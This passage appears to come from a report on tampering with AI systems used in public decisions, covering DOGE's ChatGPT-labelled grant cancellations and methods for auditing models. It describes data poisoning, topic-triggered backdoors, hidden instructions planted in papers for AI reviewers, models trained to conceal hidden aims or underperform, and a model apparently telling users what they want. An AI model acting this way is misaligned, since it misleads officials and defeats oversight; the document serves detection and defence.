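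McMahon suspected that the model was supplying whatever reasons its user seemed to want. Some models do tend to agree with the user, but the court did not test whether that had happened here. The undefined category would have caused trouble anyway. Before the March meeting, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality". The search was crude and one-sided. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, points out that it included no matching terms such as "white" or "heterosexual". But anyone who saw the list of words could tell what the search would catch, whereas ChatGPT's labels depended on a definition that nobody had written down.

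Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, objected to the labels before the cancellations went out. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects that staff had rated "not applicable" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and he recommended keeping every grant whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he could see that some made no sense. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name. Human review failed here even though McDonald caught bad labels, because he could not overrule the people using them.

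### What the figures count

The cancelled grants were worth over $100 million. Press accounts of how many ChatGPT flagged are less reliable, because the court papers contain several totals that are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants on a combined "DEI" list, some labelled by ChatGPT and some flagged by NEH staff |
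| About 400 | Grants from the Biden years that neither had flagged |
| 1,477 | Grants on the lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE kept |
| 97% | Share of active grants cancelled |

Rogelberg reported that ChatGPT had analysed 1,163 proposals and that 1,057 were flagged, which would be 91%. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for the scholars and associations that sued, shows why this is wrong. The descriptions occupy rows 2 to 1,163 of a spreadsheet, so there are 1,162, and Rogelberg's count probably included the row of headings. More importantly, the 1,057 includes grants that came from the staff's ratings rather than from ChatGPT.

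The brief does not give ChatGPT's own total, but a rough estimate is possible. If all 1,162 descriptions were of grants that staff had rated "not applicable", and the 400 or so unflagged grants were the ones that got a "No", the number that got a "Yes" is:

1,162 − 400 ≈ 760, or about 65%

The 97% is a different measure, the share of grants that ended:

1,477 ÷ (1,477 + 40) ≈ 0.97

ChatGPT's DEI label made little difference to which grants DOGE cancelled. Of the 1,477 cancelled grants, 1,057 were on the DEI list and 420 had no DEI label. Only about 460 grants lacked the label, so DOGE cancelled about 91% of them. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept, which puts the rate for labelled grants at 100%. A "Yes" from ChatGPT therefore raised a grant's chance of cancellation from about 91% to 100%.

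For most grants, then, the label gave DOGE a reason for a cancellation it would probably have made anyway. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants titled "Biden Grants". The case is strong evidence for the fourth link in the chain from poisoning to decision, because officials relied on a model's output they had barely checked. It is weaker evidence for the fifth link, that the output changed the result. The labels would have had much more effect if DOGE had cancelled only the grants on its DEI list.

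### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they punished grantees for their viewpoints and classified grants by race, sex, religion and other characteristics, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The SDNY Blog, which covers the New York federal court, quotes McMahon comparing this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and pointed out that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion.

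If that reasoning stands, an agency will find it hard to blame a model for a decision that breaks the law. It is less clear whether the same applies when someone has tampered with the model. An agency deceived this way would have chosen the tool and the question, but not the bias in the answers. It might still be at fault for acting on answers nobody had checked.

The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant payments for possible legal fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%, but she noted that any money withheld would not be available for the projects.

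### A health score that measured cost

A score near a cut-off can look reasonable and still send help to the wrong people for years, as researchers found in American health care in 2019. Such errors are harder to notice than those in DOGE's labels, which looked odd to anyone who read them.

Hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to choose patients for extra support, such as a dedicated team of nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores at a large teaching hospital, where patients in the top 3% were automatically considered for this support. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

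The model's developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input, and nobody had designed it to favour white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the distortion. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they could compare the scores with patients' actual health. They estimated that correcting it would raise Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified from 18% to 47%.

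The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the model, and told it to stop using the product unless it could show that it did not discriminate. A 2024 federal rule required health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

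These figures describe an old version of one product, and the distortion was a design mistake, not tampering. Still, an insider who wanted to divert care from one group could deliberately produce the same distortion by choosing what the model predicts. There would be no poisoned document or hidden instruction to find, and the choice would have a plausible business reason.

### Ordinary errors in school funding

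The formula with 100 equal districts simplifies how the United States distributes Title I grants, its main federal funding for schools with many poor children. How much each district receives depends largely on the Census Bureau's estimate of how many poor children live there. The bureau bases these estimates on surveys, tax records and other data, and they are quite uncertain for small districts.

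*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) estimated how much money these errors misdirect. The researchers treated the official estimates as correct, added random errors of a realistic size, and recalculated the grants many times. On average, the errors cost some districts a combined total of just over $1 billion, out of about $11.7 billion in grants. The researchers also tested the controversial practice of adding noise to the data to protect people's privacy. Even a strong version of this protection increased the misallocation by only about $50 million.

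A formula can misdirect roughly 9% of a fund without any tampering, with the losses falling particularly on disadvantaged groups. Title I combines a formula with cut-offs, which can make a small error more expensive. For one of its grants, a district qualifies only if it has more than 6,500 poor children or they make up more than 15% of its school-age population. A district at 15.1% could lose its eligibility because of an error of 0.2 percentage points, though the law cushions the loss for several years.

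Errors on this scale would also hide an attack. A 5% increase in one small district's score is well within the normal uncertainty of its poverty estimate, so an official who noticed it would have no particular reason to suspect tampering. Random errors favour a district in some years and hurt it in others, while this planted error would bring in $495,000 every year, or almost $5 million in a decade. Steed and colleagues found that averaging the data over several years reduces the harm from random errors, but averaging would not remove a distortion that persists from year to year.

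### Benefits, contracts and emergency supplies

Automated decisions about benefits have already done serious damage without any attacker. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS applied rules that people had written, but the Dutch tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to investigate using a model that learned from past cases. That model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The wider scandal over false fraud accusations led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

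Both show that an agency can act on bad scores for years while thousands of people protest individually, though neither is evidence of tampering. An outsider would struggle to corrupt such a system because it uses claimants' records, not data from the web. An insider who can edit the records or the model would find it much easier.

Applicants can tamper with a language model's assessment of their applications because they write the text it reads. The closest documented example comes from academic publishing. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers to give them favourable reviews. This was a deliberate attempt to manipulate the reviews, although the report did not show that any paper was accepted because of it. Applicants for grants and contracts have the same motive and usually more money at stake.

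The best-documented failure in procurement is again an error. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written an AI program to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that could be cancelled. The program processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of those, though it is unclear how much the flags contributed. A supplier who knew that the program ignored everything after the first few pages could have arranged its next contract to exploit this, without altering the model. Some businesses have planted notes in AI assistants' memories, but there is no evidence that this has won anyone a contract.

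AI scoring has had some of its best results in emergency aid. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo used a model that estimated poverty from mobile phone records to decide who should receive cash. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that it wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than the geographical methods the government was considering. Tampering with such a score, or with a demand forecast that decides how many tents go to each region, could do harm before anyone had time to correct it. No attack of this kind has been documented, so the risk is inferred from how quickly these decisions are made and how scarce the goods are.

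### Who would notice

Appeals work best when a few people lose a lot and know it. In December 2020 Stanford's hospitals used a formula to decide which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list, although many of them treated Covid patients. The formula gave weight to age and workplace, and the residents were young and had no fixed department. They worked in the same building, could compare results and knew what they had missed. They protested within days, and the hospitals apologised and revised the plan.

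The humanities grantees also had concentrated losses, up to $60,000 for individual scholars, and they had national associations to pay for lawyers. Even so, they found out about ChatGPT only because they sued. Their cancellation notices gave no individual reasons. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. She ruled 13 months after the cancellations, when several scholars' grant periods had already ended. The museum with the air conditioning project recovered about 70% of its award through a clause in the grant agreement.

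Appeals are nearly useless when the loss is spread across many recipients. In the $1 billion example, each of the 99 losing districts loses $5,000, or 0.05% of its grant, which is less than a lawyer would charge to investigate. The district that gained $495,000 has no reason to appeal. Recalculating the payments would not reveal the error either, because it is in the score rather than the arithmetic.

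An auditor would have to compare the scores with the original records. A random sample of ten districts has a 10% chance of including the altered one. Checking the ten districts whose scores rose most since the previous year would probably find it, unless the attacker had raised the score gradually or ordinary errors had produced ten larger jumps. Audits should therefore begin with unexplained gains, which appeals will not reveal.

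Cut-offs need a different check, because a firm whose score someone has lowered to just below the line sees only that it narrowly missed, as a fairly scored firm would. In the example with 500 applicants, officials could rescore by hand every firm within two points of the cut-off on either side. This would cover about 20 applications, or 4% of the total, and catch a two-point distortion. An attacker who added ten points could lift a firm from 79 to 89, outside that band, so officials should also rescore a few randomly chosen clear winners.

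None of these checks would have exposed the bias in the health-care score. Individual patients could not see that others with the same illnesses had higher scores, and rescoring them with the same model would have given the same results. To find bias against a group, an auditor must know who belongs to it and have a measure of need that does not come from the model, such as the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues used. Many agencies do not record group membership, and they turned to a model because they had no other measure of need.

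## Testing a model for tampering

An auditor who suspects that the model itself has been tampered with can examine its answers, its training data or its weights, but may not have access to all three. A ministry that rents a hosted assistant can do little more than ask it questions. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can also examine the weights, but often not the training data.

### Matched questions

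Suppose the trade official asks the assistant for the case against the tile duty and gets a page full of caveats. The caveats could reflect slant or good advice. To find out, the official can use the same wording to ask for the case in favour of the duty. If that answer is confident and has no caveats, the model has treated the two sides differently, even though each answer looks reasonable by itself.

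*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, built from 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Obama and Reagan. The researchers asked models to argue for and against both topics in each pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised only particular laws and movements.

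A second AI model scored the answers for framing and helpfulness. It scored framing by comparing the two answers in a pair and looking for differences such as extra caveats, moralising or a higher standard of proof. It rated the helpfulness of each answer separately. Phan and colleagues also ran an older public test called Even-handedness, which measures whether a model treats opposing requests alike, by helping with both or declining both. Higher scores are better in every column.

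| Model | Framing | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 does well on Even-handedness and badly on framing, so it usually helps both sides but writes about them differently. A ministry that checked only for refusals would miss most of that difference.

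The two new scores have weaknesses as evidence of tampering. The framing score measures how far the answers differ but not which side benefits, so a model that favours the left on half the topics and the right on the other half can score the same as one that always favours the left. The helpfulness score averages single answers, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50%, as does a model that half-helps both. An auditor would have to score the two sides separately.

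GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, including its own, although the models' ranking stayed the same when other models did the grading. The topics come from American and Western politics, and each test is a single question and answer. A trade ministry would have to write its own pairs, and should include requests for advice as well as for essays, since models that argue both sides equally well can still give slanted advice.

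### Why more questions reveal a slant but not a backdoor

Phan and colleagues describe this sort of slant as "only detectable in aggregate", and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an unslanted assistant gives the importing country the more favourable treatment in 50% of matched pairs about the duty, and a slanted one does so in 60%. One pair that favours the importing country is almost as likely to come from either assistant. Over *n* pairs, the unslanted assistant's share will typically differ from 50% by about:

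√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

With 25 pairs, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be unremarkable. With 400 pairs, it is 2.5 points, and 60% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The pairs have to cover different aspects of the dispute, because 400 rewordings of one question would reveal little about the other aspects.

Extra questions hardly help against a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". If the trigger appears in one ordinary question in a million, the chance that a random set of 10,000 test questions contains it is:

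1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

An attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident, so that an auditor's chance of setting it off is close to zero. If the trigger were the tariff code for ceramic tiles, an auditor who asked about the duty on tiles might well set it off, but the auditor would need to know to test that subject.

### Screening the training data

Before training a model, a developer can screen the data for poison by filtering out abnormal text and checking who published each document and whether anyone has altered it since. Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle to detect poison designed to look valid. They work better when each poisoned example displays the bad behaviour, as in the secret-loyalty experiment, where another model picked out the poisoned conversations.

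Both kinds of check examine documents one at a time, and a slant can come from the selection. Imagine that a developer has collected 1,000 genuine articles on the tile dispute, 500 sympathetic to each country. An insider deletes 400 of those that favour the exporters. The share favouring the importing country rises from 50% to:

500 ÷ 600 ≈ 83%

Every remaining article is accurate, comes from a real newspaper and passes every filter. To find the problem, an auditor would have to compare the final set with the original collection, which is possible only if the developer kept a list of what it removed. Even then, the insider could say that the deleted articles were repetitive or badly written, and some of them probably were.

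### Traits hidden in numbers

Even a careful reading of the training data could miss a trait passed on through subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a "teacher" model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Their April 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that the trait passes on even after any reference to it is removed, and that broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and the preferences tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

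*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect is fragile. The study repeated the experiment on open-weight models with 10,000 number sequences for each trait. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

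The effect of training also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

This is less reassuring for a ministry than for the public, because a ministry might well use LoRA to adapt a model and then run its assistant with the same standing instructions it used in training. The trait survives under those conditions. When Nief and colleagues used a prompt naming ChatGPT for both training and testing, the wolf figure reached 97.9%. Their result also leaves open what happened in the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

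The result closest to political slant comes from *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It reports that normal-looking text passed on a favourable attitude to Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom between different families of models, "with some caveats". A warmer tone about Reagan is a much simpler trait than consistently slanted trade advice, and all of these are laboratory results. They still give developers a reason to record which model wrote any artificial training data, because someone reading the data may find nothing wrong.

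### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

An auditor who has the model's weights can search for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Guessing would be impractical because a model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over a billion two-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that makes use of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model fills in the rest, often with a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, collects the phrases that recur and tries them in front of ordinary questions. If a phrase is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the question, and the output becomes more predictable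 and unlike the normal answer.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen is a small number for estimating false alarms. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, it would pass 13 in a row about one time in 20:

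0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05

The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose an agency scans 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

The last step is the weak point when the tampering is political. The scanner has to measure whether a suspected trigger makes the output worse, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone would have to write a third for a backdoor that makes trade briefings more pessimistic. The researchers also concentrated on triggers with fixed wording, but an attacker interested in tile duties might prefer to use the subject itself as the trigger, so that officials' ordinary questions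 about the duties would set it off.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor of that type, which was activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used one setting instead of 510, but the result suggests topic triggers are much harder to recover.

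*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. The method flagged every backdoor in the paper, and it initially raised no false alarms on clean models that all shared one training recipe. When the researchers varied the recipe, however, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After they adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A buyer may not know a supplier's recipe and may have few comparable clean models. For the Qwen models in the study, the alarm threshold was based on only one clean model.

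### Looking for a hidden aim

A scanner for triggers won't find a model that pursues a hidden aim whenever the subject comes up. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams investigated a model whose trainers had given it a hidden aim, to score well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The teams didn't know what the aim was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. The paper also mentions a later exercise in which access to models' answers alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

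Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each target had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about AI regulation when a user raised specific legislation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

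| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions and answers | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| The agent starts the model's answer for it | Control of the answer's opening | 51.6% |
| The agent pushes internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

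In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than chat.

The tools that used the weights did worse than these three, and the honesty tool did worse than plain chat. It often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. The weights contain useful evidence, but the agent often failed to use it.

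Sheshadri and colleagues' results for the model slanted on AI regulation are the most relevant to policy advice. In one version of that model, chat alone exposed the slant in one of 16 runs, reading the model's internal features exposed it in eight, and the raw-text tool with its helper exposed it in 15. Ordinary conversation rarely turned to the specific legislation that brought out the slant.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the trainers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession, which a competent attacker would presumably use too.

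Even these rates overstate the agent's accuracy, because it made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any of them was right. A ministry with ten suspicions about its assistant would still have to work out which one was true. The benchmark also can't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more.

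### Defences for numerical forecasts

Tests for chatbots are of little use on a model that forecasts sales or electricity demand, and defences designed for other kinds of software work poorly on it. *TimeGuard* adapted 13 of these defences to forecasting models. The best method for spotting a trigger in live data scored 0.551, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Poisoned forecasting data is hard to detect partly because an attacker may alter only some of the series in a dataset, such as 30% of the traffic sensors. A filter that judges all the series together then finds mostly normal data. A forecasting model also soon fits the poisoned data as well as the clean data, so a defence that looks for unusual errors during training misses it.

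The method proposed in TimeGuard checks each series separately. It starts training on the stretches most likely to be clean and gradually adds others. A stretch is suspect if its past is hard to reconstruct from its future, because a backdoor teaches the model to predict a false future from the trigger. It is also suspect if it looks unusually similar to other stretches, because poisoned stretches closely resemble each other. The method needs no verified clean data, but it makes training about 58% slower.

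On traffic data poisoned with the BackTime attack, the method raised the average distance between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, compared with 22.4 for the best rival defence. Across three attacks, the gain over that rival averaged 1.96 times. Normal forecasting errors on the traffic data stayed within 5% of the undefended model's. The benefit was much smaller on the electrical equipment data, where the method barely beat the same rival against BackTime and normal errors rose by about 14%. An attacker who knew both clues and tried to avoid them did only slightly better, and the defended forecasts were still about twice as far from the attacker's pattern as undefended ones.

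Obioma and colleagues clean the data before training. Their program, SafeTime, looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day and checks whether the same shape recurs more often than it does at that hour on other days. It then replaces the training targets of each suspicious series with estimates based on the other series. The method assumes that the attacker has altered a minority of the series and that the altered ones can be predicted from the rest.

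Across two attacks and five datasets, SafeTime detected 2,759 of 2,765 attacked series, or 99.8%. A backdoor's effect is the gap between the success rates with and without the trigger. Against BackTime, SafeTime cut this gap from 64.4 percentage points to 1.3, while TimeGuard left it at 18.1.

On clean data, SafeTime wrongly flagged 16 of 1,177 series. Eight of these were among the 21 weather series in the smallest dataset, where SafeTime also raised normal forecasting errors by 4.4%. A company with a couple of dozen sales series would probably get results closer to those for the weather data than to the overall average.

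SafeTime can also miss an attack on a single series. An attacker who knew how SafeTime worked poisoned 96 electricity series, saw which 95 it caught, and restored those to their original values. The backdoor in the remaining series had an effect of 54 to 57 points before the defence and 50 to 56 after it. Someone who wants to distort the forecast for one product or one region needs only one series, although Obioma and colleagues point out that the attacker had to give up nearly all the targets. Weekly orders for tiles also have no daily rhythm, so the tile maker would have to adapt the method to a yearly cycle, with far fewer repetitions to compare.

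### The baseline problem

Once an auditor has found a backdoor's trigger, asking the same question with and without the trigger shows what the backdoor does. A slant with no trigger affects every answer on the subject, so the auditor has to compare the model's answers with a baseline from outside the model.

Suppose a test scores answers on the tile dispute from −10 (entirely on the exporters' side) to +10 (entirely on the importing country's side). The ministry's assistant scores +4, its previous version scored +1, and three rival assistants average +3. The assistant's slant is then four points relative to the midpoint, three relative to its previous version and one relative to the rivals' average.

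All three comparisons are open to objection. The midpoint is neutral only if both countries have equally good arguments. The rival models were probably trained on many of the same web pages, which could be slanted themselves. The old version might have leaned too far towards the exporters, in which case the new one is an improvement.

The consistency training that improved Qwen's scores ran into this problem. Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and rewarded Qwen for answers halfway between the two. They acknowledge that if the reference answers are lopsided, the trained model will be too, and that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the position most people would accept. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the recommendations of a representative citizens' assembly. The training took only about 1,000 prompts,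 so a developer could presumably shift a model to the left or right of the middle with about as few.

Treating two positions equally can also mislead when the evidence supports one more than the other. If customs records show that exporters lost €40 million, an assistant that argues just as confidently that they lost nothing is consistent but wrong.

Even when everyone agrees that a model is slanted, the slant may come from ordinary training data, like the left-leaning text that Ceron and colleagues found, rather than from tampering. Testing the model's answers alone cannot distinguish between these causes, and a developer accused of bias can always reply that the critic is wrong about what counts as neutral.

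A ministry can avoid part of this argument by setting the baseline before it suspects tampering. Trade lawyers who have acted for exporters and for importers could write the matched questions together and agree on an acceptable range of scores. The ministry would then run the same questions on every new version of the assistant. If the score moved from +1 to +4 after an update, the supplier could not dismiss the change as a difference of opinion about neutrality, although the change might still have an innocent explanation.

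## Tracing a decision back to a tampered model

A ministry that repeats the same test questions after every update may find that its assistant's answers have changed, but not who changed them or whether the change affected a decision. To trace a decision back to tampering, an investigator has to show that someone tampered with the model or its sources, that the tampering changed the output, and that the output changed the decision, and then identify who did it.

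Tracing a minister's decision back to a tampered model can require evidence of four things: that someone tampered with the model or its inputs, that the tampering changed the output, that the output changed the decision, and who was responsible. Planted pages, edited instructions and poisoned training examples are technical traces. Evidence of what the minister would otherwise have done has to come from drafts, emails and interviews, and the attacker's name may come from a bank transfer that has nothing to do with AI. The ministry doesn't always need all four. Once it knows that a planted page changed the output, it can block the page. It needs to know whether the output changed the decision before it reopens the decision, and it needs a name before it can sue anyone.

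### Five explanations for one forecast

Suppose the official in the tile dispute asks the assistant how likely a challenge at the World Trade Organization is to succeed. Its answer is 20%, although the ministry's lawyers would have said about 50%. Tampering could explain the difference, but there are also four innocent explanations.

| Explanation | Traces to look for | Why they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
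| Tampering | A planted page, an edited instruction, or a shift on this subject alone | A patient attacker can spread the shift over months |
| Drift | Errors that grow slowly across many related questions | A change in how a supplier reports its data can cause a sudden jump |
| Inherited slant | The same lean in older versions and in rival models | Planted text that all of them absorbed looks the same |
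| A leading question | A different forecast when the official asks in neutral words | A planted page may turn up in searches for only one wording |
| Honest error | A miscopied figure, or forecasts that vary from one run to the next | Ordinary variation can also hide a small planted shift |

The official can test for a leading question in minutes by rewording it. Opening the cited pages is also quick. Comparing the assistant with an older version is more informative, but only possible if someone kept one.

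The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a rule of thumb that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one from an attack. The rule makes sense for attackers who want to disable a system. It is less useful against someone who wants to influence policy, because they have good reason to change the model's output gradually. Drift can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's examples is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would distort forecasts overnight.

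A suspicious pattern inside the model may also have an innocent cause. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cites a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. If genuine reports that mention a certain tariff code are usually pessimistic, a model may learn to produce pessimistic output whenever the code appears, just as it would if someone had planted the connection.

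The lawyers could also be wrong and the forecast right. Even a successful challenge would not show which is right, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. And when a forecast changes a decision, there may be no outcome to test it against. In this case there will be none, because a minister who accepts the quota never files the challenge.

### How many outcomes it takes

An investigator could look for a slant by comparing an assistant's average forecast across many questions with the share of events that happened. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, the true odds are close to even, and no outcome affects another. About half the events will then happen. An unslanted assistant's forecasts will average about 50%, while those of an assistant with a 5-point slant will average about 55% or 45%.

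Luck affects that share, so the sample has to be large enough for the luck to average out. If *d* is the slant, the number of resolved forecasts needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that an unslanted assistant fails the test only 5% of the time. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real slant, which means it still misses one in five. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no outcome with even odds. For slants of 5 and 10 points:

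7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 785

7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

A ministry with 50 resolved forecasts a year would need almost 16 years to detect the smaller slant. Counting right and wrong calls would be no quicker, because average accuracy is a poor indicator of slant.

An attacker who cares about one subject will leave the others alone. If only one question in ten has the 5-point slant and the investigator pools them all, the average slant is half a point:

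7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 78,500

An investigator who already suspects the subject can do much better. A collection of 7,850 forecasts would contain about 785 slanted ones, which is enough if the investigator tests them separately. But the investigator must suspect the subject before testing, because testing 20 subjects at the 5% level will turn up one "slant" on average even if nobody has tampered with the model.

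Real questions also tend to be related. If the importing country's government falls, ten forecasts about its trade policy may all turn out wrong together. Suppose that the questions come in groups of ten and that outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The required number then grows by a factor of:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 785 becomes about 2,200.

### Comparison with a trusted model

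Most of those 785 forecasts serve only to average out the luck in the events. If a second model forecasts the same events, the luck is the same for both and cancels:

(forecast A − outcome) − (forecast B − outcome) = forecast A − forecast B

What remains is the ordinary disagreement between the two models. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 points in either direction, with no consistent lean, the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point slant is:

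7.85 × 0.10² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 31

If they typically differ by 20 points, it is about 126. The investigator does not have to wait for any outcome, so the comparison could take an afternoon.

The result depends on the second model being free of the same slant. Suppose both assistants search the web and both retrieve the tile producers' fabricated study. If it moves the suspect model by 5 points and the trusted one by 4, the difference between them is only one point, and the required number is:

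7.85 × 0.10² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 785

The advantage has disappeared. If the study moves both by the full 5 points, no number of questions will reveal it.

A better comparison is with a model that cannot have received the suspect material, such as a copy of the assistant from before the fake journals existed, with web search switched off. That copy also lacks genuine news from the same period, so its forecasts may differ from the assistant's even without tampering. The comparison can show that something changed the assistant's forecasts, but to identify the cause, the investigator needs to know what material the assistant used.

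### What a decision record should hold

A decision record stores the model version, instructions, sources and output used in one decision. A useful record for the trade ministry would contain the following.

| What to keep | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|
| The full question and earlier messages in the conversation | Whether the official's wording led the model |
| The standing instructions and any stored notes about the user | Whether someone had altered them |
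| The model's name, exact version and settings | Whether the answer changed with an update, and what to rerun |
| The search queries and a dated copy of every page retrieved | Whether a planted page reached the model |
| The complete output | Which claims in the briefing came from the model |
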